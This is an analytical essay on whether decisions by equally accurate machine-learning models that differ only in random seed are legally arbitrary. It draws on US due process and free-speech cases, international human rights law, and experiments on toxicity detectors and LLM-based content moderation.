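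A lottery may be fair for one benefit but unfair for another of the same kind. If a training programme has room for a quarter of the people who qualify, its managers can reasonably draw lots. If the law grants a payment to everyone who qualifies, a lottery would deny some people what they are entitled to. Private loans are harder to classify, because a lender that refuses a reliable borrower may have plenty of money to lend. In that case the argument from scarcity does not apply, but Creel and Hellman's argument still does, because it requires only that different lenders don't all refuse the same people.

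### What people think of randomisation

Many people dislike settling such cases by chance. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 adults in the United States. After explaining that two equally good models can disagree about the same person, they asked each respondent about one of eight tasks, ranging from tax audits to airline upgrades. Respondents repeatedly chose between two ways of handling the cases on which the models disagreed. They picked a human expert 79.5% of the time when that was an option, but picked a random choice only 27.9% of the time when that was offered.

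Respondents also tended to dislike using the original model's answer, though they usually preferred it to a random choice. The two are much the same for someone who faces the system once and knows nothing about how the developer chose the model. The researchers suggest that respondents may have been imagining repeated encounters, or may have valued the predictability of a fixed model.

Respondents were more willing to accept chance when the decision offered a reward than when it imposed a punishment. Many of those asked about airline upgrades suggested choosing at random before they had seen any list of options. This fits the distinction between sharing out a scarce good and imposing a burden, although the survey did not test that explanation.

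Learning that models disagreed did not lower respondents' overall ratings of a system's fairness. They became slightly more doubtful about its decisions and slightly more comfortable with its use. This somewhat supports Creel and Hellman's view that isolated arbitrary decisions are not a serious wrong, but the test was mild. The researchers never told respondents that the models disagreed about them personally, nor did they describe someone whom every employer had rejected.

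### Unequal arbitrariness under Canadian law

*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, by Ganesh and colleagues, argues that arbitrariness may also be unlawful under Canadian employment law when it falls more heavily on one group. They imagine an employer in Ontario choosing between two hiring models that perform equally well and recommend people from each ethnic group at fair rates. Both models recommend the same people from the majority, but they recommend different people from a minority. A rejected minority candidate then sues.

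Under the Moore test, from a 2012 decision of Canada's Supreme Court, the candidate must show that they have a characteristic the law protects, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in that impact. Adverse impact is the hardest to show because the minority as a whole gets its fair share of recommendations. The researchers argue that unpredictability is itself a burden. Majority candidates can work out which jobs are worth applying for and how to improve their chances, while minority candidates depend more on which model the employer happened to choose. If a court agreed, the employer could still try to justify the difference under the separate Meiorin test.

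No court has decided such a case, and a real candidate would rarely know that a rival model existed. The researchers' own evidence concerns gender, not ethnicity. In records of 2,779 applications to Canadian companies, predictions for women varied more between models. But the argument requires only that an employer not impose more unpredictability on one protected group than on others. It does not depend on a general right to predictable decisions, which Creel and Hellman reject.

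The same reasoning could be a problem for deliberate lotteries. If models disagree more often about minority applicants, a lottery based on that disagreement will decide more of their cases at random. An employer might answer that the lottery gives a chance to people whom a single model would have rejected, but it would probably have to make that argument under the Meiorin test.

Discrimination law also fails to cover the harm that Creel and Hellman consider greatest. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that people have no discrimination claim if one model dominates an industry and keeps rejecting them for reasons unrelated to any protected characteristic. They suggest that regulators use competition law instead, for example to stop dominant developers from keeping training data to themselves. They also warn that rival companies' models might still reject the same people if they were all trained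 on the same data. Kim and colleagues found similar errors across companies, which makes this a realistic concern, so more competitors would not be enough unless their models made different mistakes.

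## When do courts reject arbitrary decisions whatever their accuracy?

People can demand more of a government than of a private lender or employer. The US Constitution forbids the federal and state governments from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts count many public benefits and public jobs as property. Judges decide how much process a person is due mainly by looking at the risk of error. Under a different body of law, they also reject some government policies as arbitrary without asking how often those policies reach the right result.

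### Due process and the risk of error

The due process test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency considered reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and ended the payments. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

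The Court weighed three factors. One was Eldridge's own interest in the payments. Another was the risk that the existing procedure would take benefits away by mistake, together with the probable value of any extra safeguard. The last was the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard. Roughly, a court applying the test will require a safeguard when

(reduction in the risk of error) × (harm done by each error) > (cost of the safeguard).

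Judges don't calculate this, and the Court put no numbers on it when it ruled against Eldridge. Wrongly ending disability benefits could do serious harm, since people waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing, but probably less than wrongly ending welfare, because disability benefits did not depend on financial need. The risk of error seemed low because most decisions would turn on routine medical reports, and recipients could have the evidence examined and reply in writing. Giving a hearing to everyone who asked would have cost too much.

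Two equally accurate models create the same overall risk of error, so a judge applying this test has no reason to prefer either, or to object if a random seed determined which one was used. This result fits Mashaw's complaint that due process had come to serve only accuracy. The Court also judged the procedure by how officials decide most disability cases. Under that approach, a system could do well even if it were reliable for most people but no better than a coin toss for a few.

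Disagreement between models can still matter as evidence of where the errors are. Suppose a state uses a model with 93% accuracy to decide whether to end benefits in 10,000 cases, and 700 of the decisions are wrong. If equally accurate models split evenly over 400 of the cases, the one in use is probably wrong about roughly 200 of them. Officials could therefore catch up to 200 of the 700 errors by reviewing only those 400 cases, or 4% of the total. A claimant could argue that this review is worth its cost. But her complaint would be about avoidable errors, and the role of chance would matter only because it helped officials find them.

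### A coin flip by a federal agency

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how U.S. federal agencies make decisions, gives courts a separate power to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court's decision in *Judulang v. Holder* (2011) shows how using this power differs from counting errors.

Joel Judulang had lived in the United States since 1974, when he arrived from the Philippines aged eight. In 1988 he took part in a fight in which someone else shot and killed a person, and he pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. The government began to deport him for that conviction in 2005. Long-term residents with old convictions could ask the Attorney General to let them stay, but the Board of Immigration Appeals decided that Judulang could not.

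The Board reached this result by comparing two lists of crimes in the immigration statutes, one for deportation and one for refusing entry. A resident could apply only if officials had charged him under a deportation category that covered roughly the same crimes as a category on the entry list. Judulang's category, crimes of violence, included simple assault and minor burglary, which the closest entry category left out. His own crime, manslaughter, fell within both. The Court saw no connection between this mismatch and whether he should be allowed to stay.

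The Court wrote that if the Board had chosen eligible applicants by flipping a coin, "we would reverse the policy in an instant". It added that low cost could not justify an arbitrary policy, and that flipping a coin would be as arbitrary the thousandth time as the first. The Court didn't decide whether Judulang deserved to stay, or even whether people in his position should be able to apply, so its objection did not depend on how often the Board's rule picked the right people.

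The Court accepted that the Board might have good reasons to limit who could apply, but required its method to relate to the purposes of immigration law or the appropriate operation of the system. That wording may allow a lottery when an agency has too few places to give out. The government, however, defended the rule on the basis of the statute's text, past practice and cost, and did not claim that the number of waivers was fixed.

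Most of the Court's reasoning concerns decisions made on an irrelevant basis, like the coach's choice of runners by the colour of their sneakers. An agency whose model relies on relevant features can answer that objection. But the Court also found arbitrariness in how officials chose charges, which looks more like the problem of random seeds. Officials could often choose between several charges for the same conviction, and only some charges allowed the person to apply. One official's choice could therefore lead to deportation when another's, in an identical case, would have given the person a chance to stay. The government offered no reason to think that officials followed any scheme in choosing.

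This is a fair description of predictive multiplicity if two training runs replace the two officials. But the Court did not hold that multiplicity is unlawful, because it had already rejected the Board's rule as irrelevant to the merits. An agency could also answer a charge of arbitrariness by explaining how it chose its model. The Court called the duty to give a reasoned explanation "not a high bar". An agency that compared several training runs and recorded why it preferred one might well meet that duty, but an agency that never considered the random seed would find it harder.

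### Scores that nobody could check

In 2011, Houston's school district began rating its teachers with software made by SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The district classed teachers who scored −2 or lower as ineffective, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers. SAS kept its code secret from the teachers and the district.

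In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' procedural claim to go to trial. Teachers could not verify their scores, and the district did not check them. The teachers' expert witness could not reproduce the scores despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. When the district found a mistake in one score, it would not promptly correct it. A correction would have required paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's score.

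The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. The Houston court thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because chemists broadly agree on how to detect a drug, while researchers disagree about how to measure good teaching.

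The court used "accuracy" to mean only that the software had calculated a score correctly from the right data, which is narrower than the share of decisions that are correct. The teachers did not have to show that any particular score was wrong. The fault was that secrecy left them no way to contest their scores. The court did not order SAS to reveal its code, but it reasoned that if a secret algorithm prevents a public employer from giving its staff due process, the employer has to stop using it for such decisions.

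The teachers also argued that the ratings were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them, partly because the scores were volatile and varied greatly with the model or test used. This argument, which is close to a complaint about multiplicity, failed. The court accepted the criticisms for the sake of argument but held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The court also discussed a Tennessee case in which a judge had found a 68% confidence level sufficient for similar ratings.

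Under such a lenient standard, two models can rate the same teacher differently and both be rational, so the difference is no reason for a court to reject either. The same expert saw no meaningful difference between scores of −2.01 and −1.99, although they led to different ratings. This helped only the teachers' procedural claim, by showing that a tiny calculation error could lead to a teacher losing their job.

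The case never went to trial. The district settled by paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing to stop using the ratings, American School & University reported in *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

A year before the Houston ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), although the judge had considered a risk score calculated by a secret method. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a police officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The COMPAS tool rated him a high risk on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge cited this as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the developer would not reveal how the tool calculated it.

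The Wisconsin court replied that the defendant could check the information behind the score, such as his record of 12 arrests, and argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. That would help him find false entries in his file, but not faults in how the tool weighed true ones. The score also mattered less than the Houston teachers' ratings. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. In Houston, the district had made low ratings a ground for ending a teacher's employment, and the court did not believe hearing officers could freely ignore them.

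The Wisconsin court considered error and secrecy and found no violation of due process, but it limited how judges may use the tool. They may not rely on a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely be supervised in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must include warnings, among others, that the developer keeps the method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

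None of these warnings covers the possibility that an equally accurate tool would have rated the same person differently. The court cited a 2007 review for California's prison system, which found no sound evidence that different evaluators using COMPAS would rate people consistently, but it also cited a later California study that described the tool as reliable. Cooper and others trained their own models on COMPAS records and did not test the commercial tool, so their experiments do not settle the question.

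Still, the duty to give independent reasons offers some protection against arbitrariness. If a judge's other reasons are enough to justify the sentence, it does not matter which of several tools the state bought. The protection is weaker if the judge saw the score first and gave more weight to facts that agreed with it.

### When a good average was no defence

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for institutional care. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and software converted the answers into a yearly budget. For one woman, the software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments.

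In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found serious problems with the data the state used to build its budget tool. The state started with 3,512 records but used only 733, largely because the others contained errors or gaps. One record showed a budget of $24 million. State staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little money.

The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge replied that "averages do not negate specifics". The staff's estimates implied that roughly 360 to 540 of the programme's 3,600 or so participants had inadequate budgets. The state had never checked the number. It had also abolished a form of human review in which officials had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That figure probably overstates how often the tool was wrong, because people with inadequate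 budgets had the most reason to ask for a review, but it shows how much the review mattered to them.

The court held that the tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives" people of their property and so violates due process. Here "arbitrarily" refers to taking away benefits based on a tool that the state had little reason to trust. The same answers always produced the same budget, so the outcome did not vary by chance from one run to the next. A different selection of records might have produced different budgets, and the state's analyst had noticed that one region was underrepresented, but the court treated this as further evidence of error.

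The people affected also had little chance to get errors corrected. An appeal could succeed only if someone needed more money for "health and safety", which the state had never defined. Officials gave no reasons when they denied a request at the first stage. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them. At hearings, the state would not let people use the assessment booklet their scores were based on, because a publisher owned the copyright. The court applied the *Mathews* factors to the booklet and found that the risk of error outweighed the possible harm to the publisher. The faults in Idaho were therefore error and the lack of a way to contest it, and secrecy made budgets even harder to contest.

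The Idaho court condemned an unreliable tool and the Houston court tolerated a blunt one, but they were deciding different legal questions. The Houston judge was deciding whether the ratings were a rational means to a legitimate goal, which is an easy standard for a government to meet. The Idaho judge was considering whether the state's procedure took benefits away too unreliably. A claimant's chances may therefore depend on which of these complaints she makes about the same tool.

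The Idaho court's reasoning could help people whose cases are decided differently by equally accurate models. A state that knows its tool fails a sizeable minority of people can't rely on the tool's average performance if it makes no effort to find them, and comparing models is one way to find them. The court ordered the state to plan improvements and regular testing, but did not require perfection. The ACLU of Idaho reports on its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the parties settled in 2016, that the state has yet to introduce a fair new system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. The ACLU represents the participants, so this is one side's account.

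### A wider meaning in human rights law

International human rights law uses "arbitrary" in a broader sense than any of these American rulings. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary arrest and detention. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains in *General comment No. 35* (2014) that a detention can be authorised by a country's own law and still be arbitrary. The Committee takes the term to include inappropriateness, injustice, unpredictability and lack of due process, and also considers whether a detention is reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

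Suppose a country's law lets judges hold defendants before trial if their risk score exceeds a threshold, and one defendant's score exceeds it only because of the random seed. Her detention is lawful under that country's rules, but her lawyer could still call it arbitrary, since she could not have predicted it and nobody can say why the seed should decide whether she goes free. The lawyer might not need to mention the seed, because unnecessary detention would be arbitrary even if every possible model had given her the same score.

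The broad definition helps detainees, but it also means that a decision can be arbitrary without involving chance. An unjust rule can be arbitrary in the Committee's sense even if a computer applies it to everyone in the same way. The comment is an interpretation of the treaty, not a court judgment, and it deals with detention. The Committee covers freedom of expression in a separate comment, No. 34.

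### One outcome or many possible ones

Lawyers may overlook the role of chance because they usually examine one model at a time. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa argue that legal writing about machine learning focuses on individual decisions and on a model's overall error rate. They want lawyers to also consider the distribution of outcomes, meaning all the results the same training process could have produced and how likely each was.

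They illustrate this with two people who apply for credit. If a lender trained many models in the same way, each applicant would receive a range of scores, and in their example the two ranges overlap. Some models would give both applicants the same score, while others would give them clearly different scores. A court that examines only the deployed model will see two definite scores and no sign that another training run might have scored the applicants the same.

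Even a model's compliance with the law can depend on chance. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa describe an experiment by Qian and colleagues, who repeatedly trained models with the same procedure, data and software seed. The models should in theory have been identical, but measures of their fairness varied by up to 12.6%. In some cases one model met a US legal threshold for fairness on the test data while another failed it. A regulator who tested only one model could therefore approve or reject a developer's method by chance.

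The experiment also shows that an expert witness who knows the seed may still be unable to recreate the model that decided a case. Some of the variation has other sources, such as choices that PyTorch, a machine learning library, makes during training to speed up calculations. A PyTorch setting removes much of this variation but can slow training considerably. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa add that such variation may not follow known probabilities, so an expert can't always calculate how likely a different result was.

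Cooper, Frankle and De Sa conclude that machine learning does not fit the slogan "code is law", the idea that software can regulate behaviour much as legal rules do. People who use the slogan usually have in mind programs with fixed if-then rules, but machine learning needs some randomness to work. Judges also differ from one another, but Cooper and colleagues argue that law remains largely predictable, that officials have to answer for their decisions, and that the legal system treats contradictions as faults to be corrected.

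Cooper later suggested that such software may be closer to a legal standard than to a legal rule. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which different judges may apply differently. The comparison makes variation in the software's results seem less foreign to law, but judges are expected to explain the result when they apply a standard, and developers have no comparable explanation for the effect of a random seed.

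Law and machine learning differ less than this argument implies. Under *Mathews*, courts already consider how a procedure performs across many people, but they seldom consider how one person would have fared under several equally good versions of it. The passage in *Judulang* about two officials who could charge the same person differently shows that judges can reason this way when someone gives them evidence of the alternatives.

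### What a claimant would have to prove

A claim based on multiplicity alone would allege that a decision depended on an unexplained choice between equally accurate models, without alleging that the decision was wrong. The claimant would need a legal right to a proper procedure. The Houston teachers' contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs, but the Tennessee court held that teachers there had no such interest in performance bonuses. Due process also binds only governments, so someone refused a loan by a private bank would have to rely on other law.

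She would then have to show that the model's output decided her case. Loomis could not, because the judge had other reasons for the sentence and said they were enough.

She would have to show that models as accurate as the one in use give almost evenly divided results in her case, and the agency could dispute which models count as equally accurate. She would also need the agency's data and a description of its method to train those models. The Houston expert's failure to reproduce the ratings shows that secrecy could end her claim at this stage, so she might first have to win a dispute over access. In Idaho, the parties agreed that participants and the public could inspect and copy the data and methods behind the budgets.

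A group may find this easier to prove than an individual would. The Houston court held that teachers who faced a realistic threat of losing their jobs could seek an order against the ratings before being dismissed. A union could seek such an order before anyone knows whose job is at risk, and show how many of its members' ratings depend on the choice of model.

Even with this evidence, she would probably lose if the court only required the tool to be rational, as the Houston court did when it rejected the complaint about varying scores. If the court applied *Mathews*, the evidence would help her mainly by showing that the agency could cheaply prevent errors. *Judulang* offers the best chance for a claim that doesn't depend on error, at least against a federal agency. There, she would argue that the programme's purposes don't explain why one seed should decide her case.

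The agency would reply that it had to use some model and that this one was as good as any other. That reply is weakest when the models split evenly on a case, because the agency could have sent it to an official. If the applicant won, she would probably get a fresh decision rather than the benefit itself. When Judulang won, his case went back for further proceedings, with no guarantee that he could stay in the country.

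None of the three courts that examined automated tools accepted a claim of this kind. The Houston teachers came closest when they complained that scores varied with the model, but that part of their case failed. None of the courts had to decide what follows when half of a set of equally accurate models would have reached the opposite result. The rulings date from 2016 and 2017, before Marx and colleagues published their measurements of predictive multiplicity, and later courts may have gone further.

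## What does chance in content moderation do to free expression?

A complaint about chance may be more likely to succeed when the government restricts speech, because American courts sometimes strike down a permit scheme without asking whether officials wrongly refused anyone a permit. A speaker who brought such a complaint against an automated moderator would still need evidence of how often its decisions depend on chance. Gomez and colleagues, who likened these systems to a judge flipping coins, ran an experiment to measure how often this happens.

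### Forty versions of one toxicity detector

Gomez and colleagues tested eight toxicity detectors from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The most accurate was ToxiGen-RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained further to label sentences as toxic or not. Gomez and colleagues repeated this further training 40 times on the same 4,601 sentences, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the model's last layer and the order of the sentences. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy they could not statistically distinguish from the original's.

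The 35 versions then classified text from four research collections. At least two of them disagreed on 34.2% of the items, and two versions picked at random disagreed on an average of 8.3%. The researchers repeated the test with another detector, trained on online comments from competitions run by Jigsaw, a Google unit. They kept 18 of its 20 versions, which had an arbitrariness rate of 23.9% and an average pairwise disagreement of 6.9%. The lower arbitrariness rate may partly reflect the smaller number of versions, since adding versions can only raise it.

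All four collections are difficult. ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written statements that insult a group without using slurs or swear words, and people helped write DynaHate specifically to fool detectors. The table gives the results for ToxiGen-RoBERTa and its 35 versions and, for comparison, the approximate accuracy of a program that always chooses the more common label.

| Collection | Accuracy of the original detector | Accuracy of always choosing the more common label | Arbitrariness rate | Average pairwise disagreement |
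|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ToxiGen** | 83.4% | 57.5% | 28.6% | 6.8% |
| **DynaHate** | 58.1% | 56.3% | 34.1% | 8.4% |
| **Social Bias Frames** | 64.1% | 53.2% | 35.7% | 8.7% |
| **HateExplain** | 67.8% | 59.4% | 31.9% | 8.0% |

On DynaHate, the detector did barely better than a program that labels every post harmless. That is reason enough not to let it remove posts like those in DynaHate, whatever its arbitrariness rate. Accuracy was lower outside ToxiGen, probably partly because the collections define toxicity differently. Annotators for Social Bias Frames judged whether a post could offend anyone, while DynaHate's definition covers only abuse aimed at characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin.

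The ToxiGen results better show how a detector performs at the job it was built for. Gomez and colleagues report that the retrained versions were 85.0% accurate on average there, yet gave conflicting predictions for 28.6% of the test sentences. The versions still shared most of their mistakes. If two versions each misclassify 15% of sentences and disagree on 6.8%, they must both misclassify 11.6%, which is more than three quarters of each one's errors. If one version removed a harmless post, a version trained with another seed would therefore probably have removed it too.

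### How even were the splits?

On a typical contested post, about 5 of the 35 versions disagreed with the other 30. This is a less even split than a fair coin would give, although Gomez and colleagues write that in 34% of cases "the judge flips a coin". The split can be estimated from their figures. Average pairwise disagreement was 0.083 across all posts, and versions can only disagree about contested posts, which made up 0.342 of the total, so the average on those posts was 0.083/0.342, or 0.243. If a share p of the versions is in the minority, the chance that two randomly chosen versions disagree is about 2p(1 − p), which equals 0.243 when p is about 0.14. The researchers report the same split, 14% to 86%, but keep the comparison with a coin.

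The 24.3% average disagreement on contested posts could come from very different splits among the 35 versions. When only one version dissents on a post, 5.7% of pairs disagree, compared with 51.4% when the versions split almost evenly, 17 to 18. Near-even splits could make up at most about 41% of contested posts, or 14% of all posts, if all the remaining contested posts had a single dissenter. There might also be no near-even splits, if every contested post split about 5 to 30.

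This range matters because one model's output gives almost no reason for a decision only when equally accurate models split almost evenly. In this experiment, they did so on somewhere between 0% and 14% of posts, far less than 34%.

The size of the split affects what a post's author can complain about, though Gomez and colleagues could reply that it is irrelevant because they consider the randomness itself the violation. If 30 versions would remove a post and the platform uses one of them, the author has lost little through the choice of seed. If 30 versions would keep the post and the platform uses one of the other five, the author has a strong complaint, but mainly because the removal is probably a mistake. By the same arithmetic, a version picked at random would go against the majority on about 5% to 7% of all posts.

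### Which posts were contested?

The arbitrariness rate varied with the group that a post targeted. Among the versions trained on ToxiGen, it was 35% for anti-LGBTQ posts and around 30% for posts that attacked women or men. The differences were larger among the versions trained on Jigsaw's comments, which gave conflicting predictions for 38% of posts about race and 20% of misogynist or misandrist posts. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a training set with similar numbers of examples for each group, like ToxiGen, may spread the disagreement more evenly.

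These figures concern the people a post is about, who may not have written it. If a detector gives conflicting predictions about a racist insult, the target may lose protection, while the author of a harmless post about racism may lose a chance to speak if predictions about that post conflict. An arbitrariness rate counts conflicting predictions regardless of the correct label, so it doesn't separate these two harms.

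The researchers also used two further datasets, which recorded each annotator's vote, to check whether the models had merely picked up disagreements among annotators. The versions conflicted more often over posts that had divided the annotators, but they also conflicted over many posts that every annotator had labelled the same way. This is some of the strongest evidence that the seed can matter even when a case is not close.

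In one of the collections, some posts had only one annotator, so agreement among annotators means less there than in WikiDetox, a set of comments from Wikipedia discussions with at least eight annotators per comment. On WikiDetox, the 40 versions of the first detector gave conflicting predictions for 26.5% of comments, while the 20 versions of the Jigsaw detector did so for only 4.7%. The Jigsaw detector had an advantage because its training data included WikiDetox.

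### From conflicting models to human rights

Gomez and colleagues interpret these results through the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 19 requires any restriction on speech to have a basis in law and to be necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee explains these requirements in its *General comment No. 34* (2011). A restriction must rest on a public rule precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. The rule must also guide the officials who enforce it, and may not give them unfettered discretion over what to restrict. To show that a restriction is necessary, a state must identify the specific threat and show that the expression is directly connected to it. The restriction must also be proportionate, so a state may not use it if a less intrusive measure would work.

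The researchers read these conditions together with Article 14, on fair hearings, and argue that a decision that changes with the seed does not follow a rule. But a rule can be clear even if its enforcement is unreliable, just as a speed limit is still precise if the camera that enforces it sometimes misreads number plates. Variation caused by the seed also isn't discretion in the ordinary sense, and a platform's moderators can't change a deployed model's outputs at will.

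The requirement of necessity addresses the problem better. Suppose a state orders a platform to remove a post because a model scored it as dangerous, but half of a set of equally accurate models would have scored it as harmless. The score is then very weak evidence that this particular post threatens anyone. The state can't justify the removal by citing the model's average accuracy, because it has to justify the individual restriction. Chance weakens the justification, but even if every model scored the post as dangerous, the same objection would apply if nobody could identify a threat.

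Article 26 guarantees equality before the law and protection against discrimination. Gomez and colleagues argue that a system violates it whenever the arbitrariness rate differs between groups, even if the difference has a clear explanation. This is stricter than the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 18* (1989), which says that different treatment is not always discrimination, provided that the criteria are reasonable and objective and the aim is legitimate. Under the Committee's test, a higher rate of disagreement between models about anti-LGBTQ posts might be defensible if it arises because more of those posts rely on hints and irony, but it would be much harder to defend if the developer collected too few examples.

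### What if the moderator is a private company?

The Covenant binds states, and most moderators work for companies. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that "toxic" is not a legal category. They expect detectors of illegal speech to disagree similarly, but did not test any. A platform may forbid rudeness that no state could lawfully ban, and the Covenant offers little guidance on how consistently the platform must enforce such a rule.

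The argument is much stronger when a state requires the removal. During the 2022 elections, Brazil's electoral courts ordered platforms to take down posts "similar" to ones the courts had already ruled against. Platforms had one to three hours to comply. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company facing this deadline may use a model to decide what counts as similar. If that decision depends on a random seed, the state has restricted someone's speech without a judge considering the post, and it can't easily describe the result as a private company's choice.

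Some scholars think it is a mistake to judge moderation one post at a time. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2020) that platforms handle too many posts to treat each one as protected by a right that overrides everything else. In her view, they have to balance interests across the whole system, accept that some decisions will be wrong, and decide which errors to prefer and how many to accept. The communication scholar Mike Ananny argues in *Probably Speech, Maybe Free* (2019) that online speech already depends on probabilities, and asks who gets to set them.

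Douek's argument is probably the best defence of a platform whose model sometimes errs. A company that removes posts scoring above 0.9 can explain why it accepts more missed abuse to reduce wrongful removals. Two equally accurate models may also harm the audience about equally, because each removes about as much harmless speech. But Gomez and colleagues reply that the harm to one author is no smaller because the same model corrected a mistake elsewhere. Douek's argument also doesn't explain why a random seed that nobody examined should decide whose posts are wrongly removed. The seed doesn't reflect a judgment about harms that critics could dispute, as the threshold does.

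### Permits without standards

Under American constitutional law, speakers can sometimes challenge a permit rule without proving that any decision made under it was wrong. Lakewood, a city in Ohio, required newspapers to get the mayor's permission before placing vending boxes on public property. The mayor could refuse, or impose any conditions he considered necessary and reasonable. A Cleveland newspaper sued without applying for a permit. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the challenge and held that the mayor's discretion violated the First Amendment. The Court reasoned that speakers who need an official's goodwill may censor themselves, and that without standards a judge can hardly tell a legitimate refusal from censorship.

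In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a Georgia county that charged up to $1,000 a day for a permit to demonstrate. An administrator set the amount and didn't have to explain it. The Court struck down the scheme because nothing in the ordinance prevented the administrator from charging people more because of their views, whether or not that had ever happened. The Court also objected that the fee could rise with the expected cost of policing a hostile crowd, which made unpopular speech more expensive.

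If a city used a classifier to decide which groups could demonstrate, both of the Court's worries in *Lakewood* would apply to some extent. Organisers who couldn't predict the outcome might soften their message, although Gomez and colleagues did not test whether unstable moderation has this effect. A judge who saw only the deployed model would also struggle to tell whether a refusal was due to the application or to chance in training.

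However, the doctrine is meant to stop officials from favouring some views over others. A seed that the city fixed before anyone applied can't have been chosen to silence a particular group. The danger arises when an official can choose among equally accurate models after seeing who has applied. If 14% of models would refuse an application, an official who trained 15 models would have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.86¹⁵) of finding at least one that refused it. The official could then deploy that model and truthfully report that it was as accurate as the others.

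The city could prevent this by publishing its seed, data and method in advance. That would leave the official with no choice to abuse, but the outcome would still depend just as much on chance. So the permit cases support a complaint about hidden discretion over models more than one about randomness. A toxicity classifier would also face a more basic objection, because the First Amendment protects much offensive speech.

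The cases are also of little use against a private platform, since the First Amendment restrains only the government. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its main feed as the platform's own expression. A platform might therefore challenge a law that required more consistent moderation as unconstitutional.

### Humanities grants sorted with ChatGPT

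In a recent American case about a language model and speech, the fault was bias against certain views. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. The grants were worth more than $100 million (Collins, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). Staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had used artificial intelligence, including ChatGPT, to find grants related to race, sex or ethnicity (Free Speech Center, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities (2026)*).

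In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) held that the mass cancellations of humanities grants violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that Judge Colleen McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the cancellations.

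The ruling would have been the same if ChatGPT had sorted every grant the same way on every run, because the search would still have targeted disfavoured subjects. The case therefore doesn't support the claim that chance violates free expression, and consistency can even make censorship more thorough.

One part of the decision may still matter for arbitrary systems. The government argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*. If a government must answer for the views its software singles out, it would be odd to let it disown a decision because a random seed determined it.

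### Moderators that read the policy

The detectors in the Gomez experiment were trained on labelled examples, without a written policy. Many newer systems are general-purpose language models that apply a policy included in their prompt. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested several of these models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements.

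On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation service. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system found. Gemini found 67% of the rule-breaking posts, but 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. Bluesky's service flagged no harmless posts but found only 12% of the rule-breaking ones. Someone mainly worried about wrongful removals might still prefer Bluesky's service despite its lower score. When given the full policy, none of the four leading models flagged any of another 1,000 posts from verified organisations, so ordinary news and public information seemed safe.

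The models also agreed with one another most of the time. The researchers compared two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on posts that Bluesky had already labelled harmful. Agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and it was higher on the other posts. When the researchers changed how much of the policy a model received, 95% to 96% of its decisions stayed the same.

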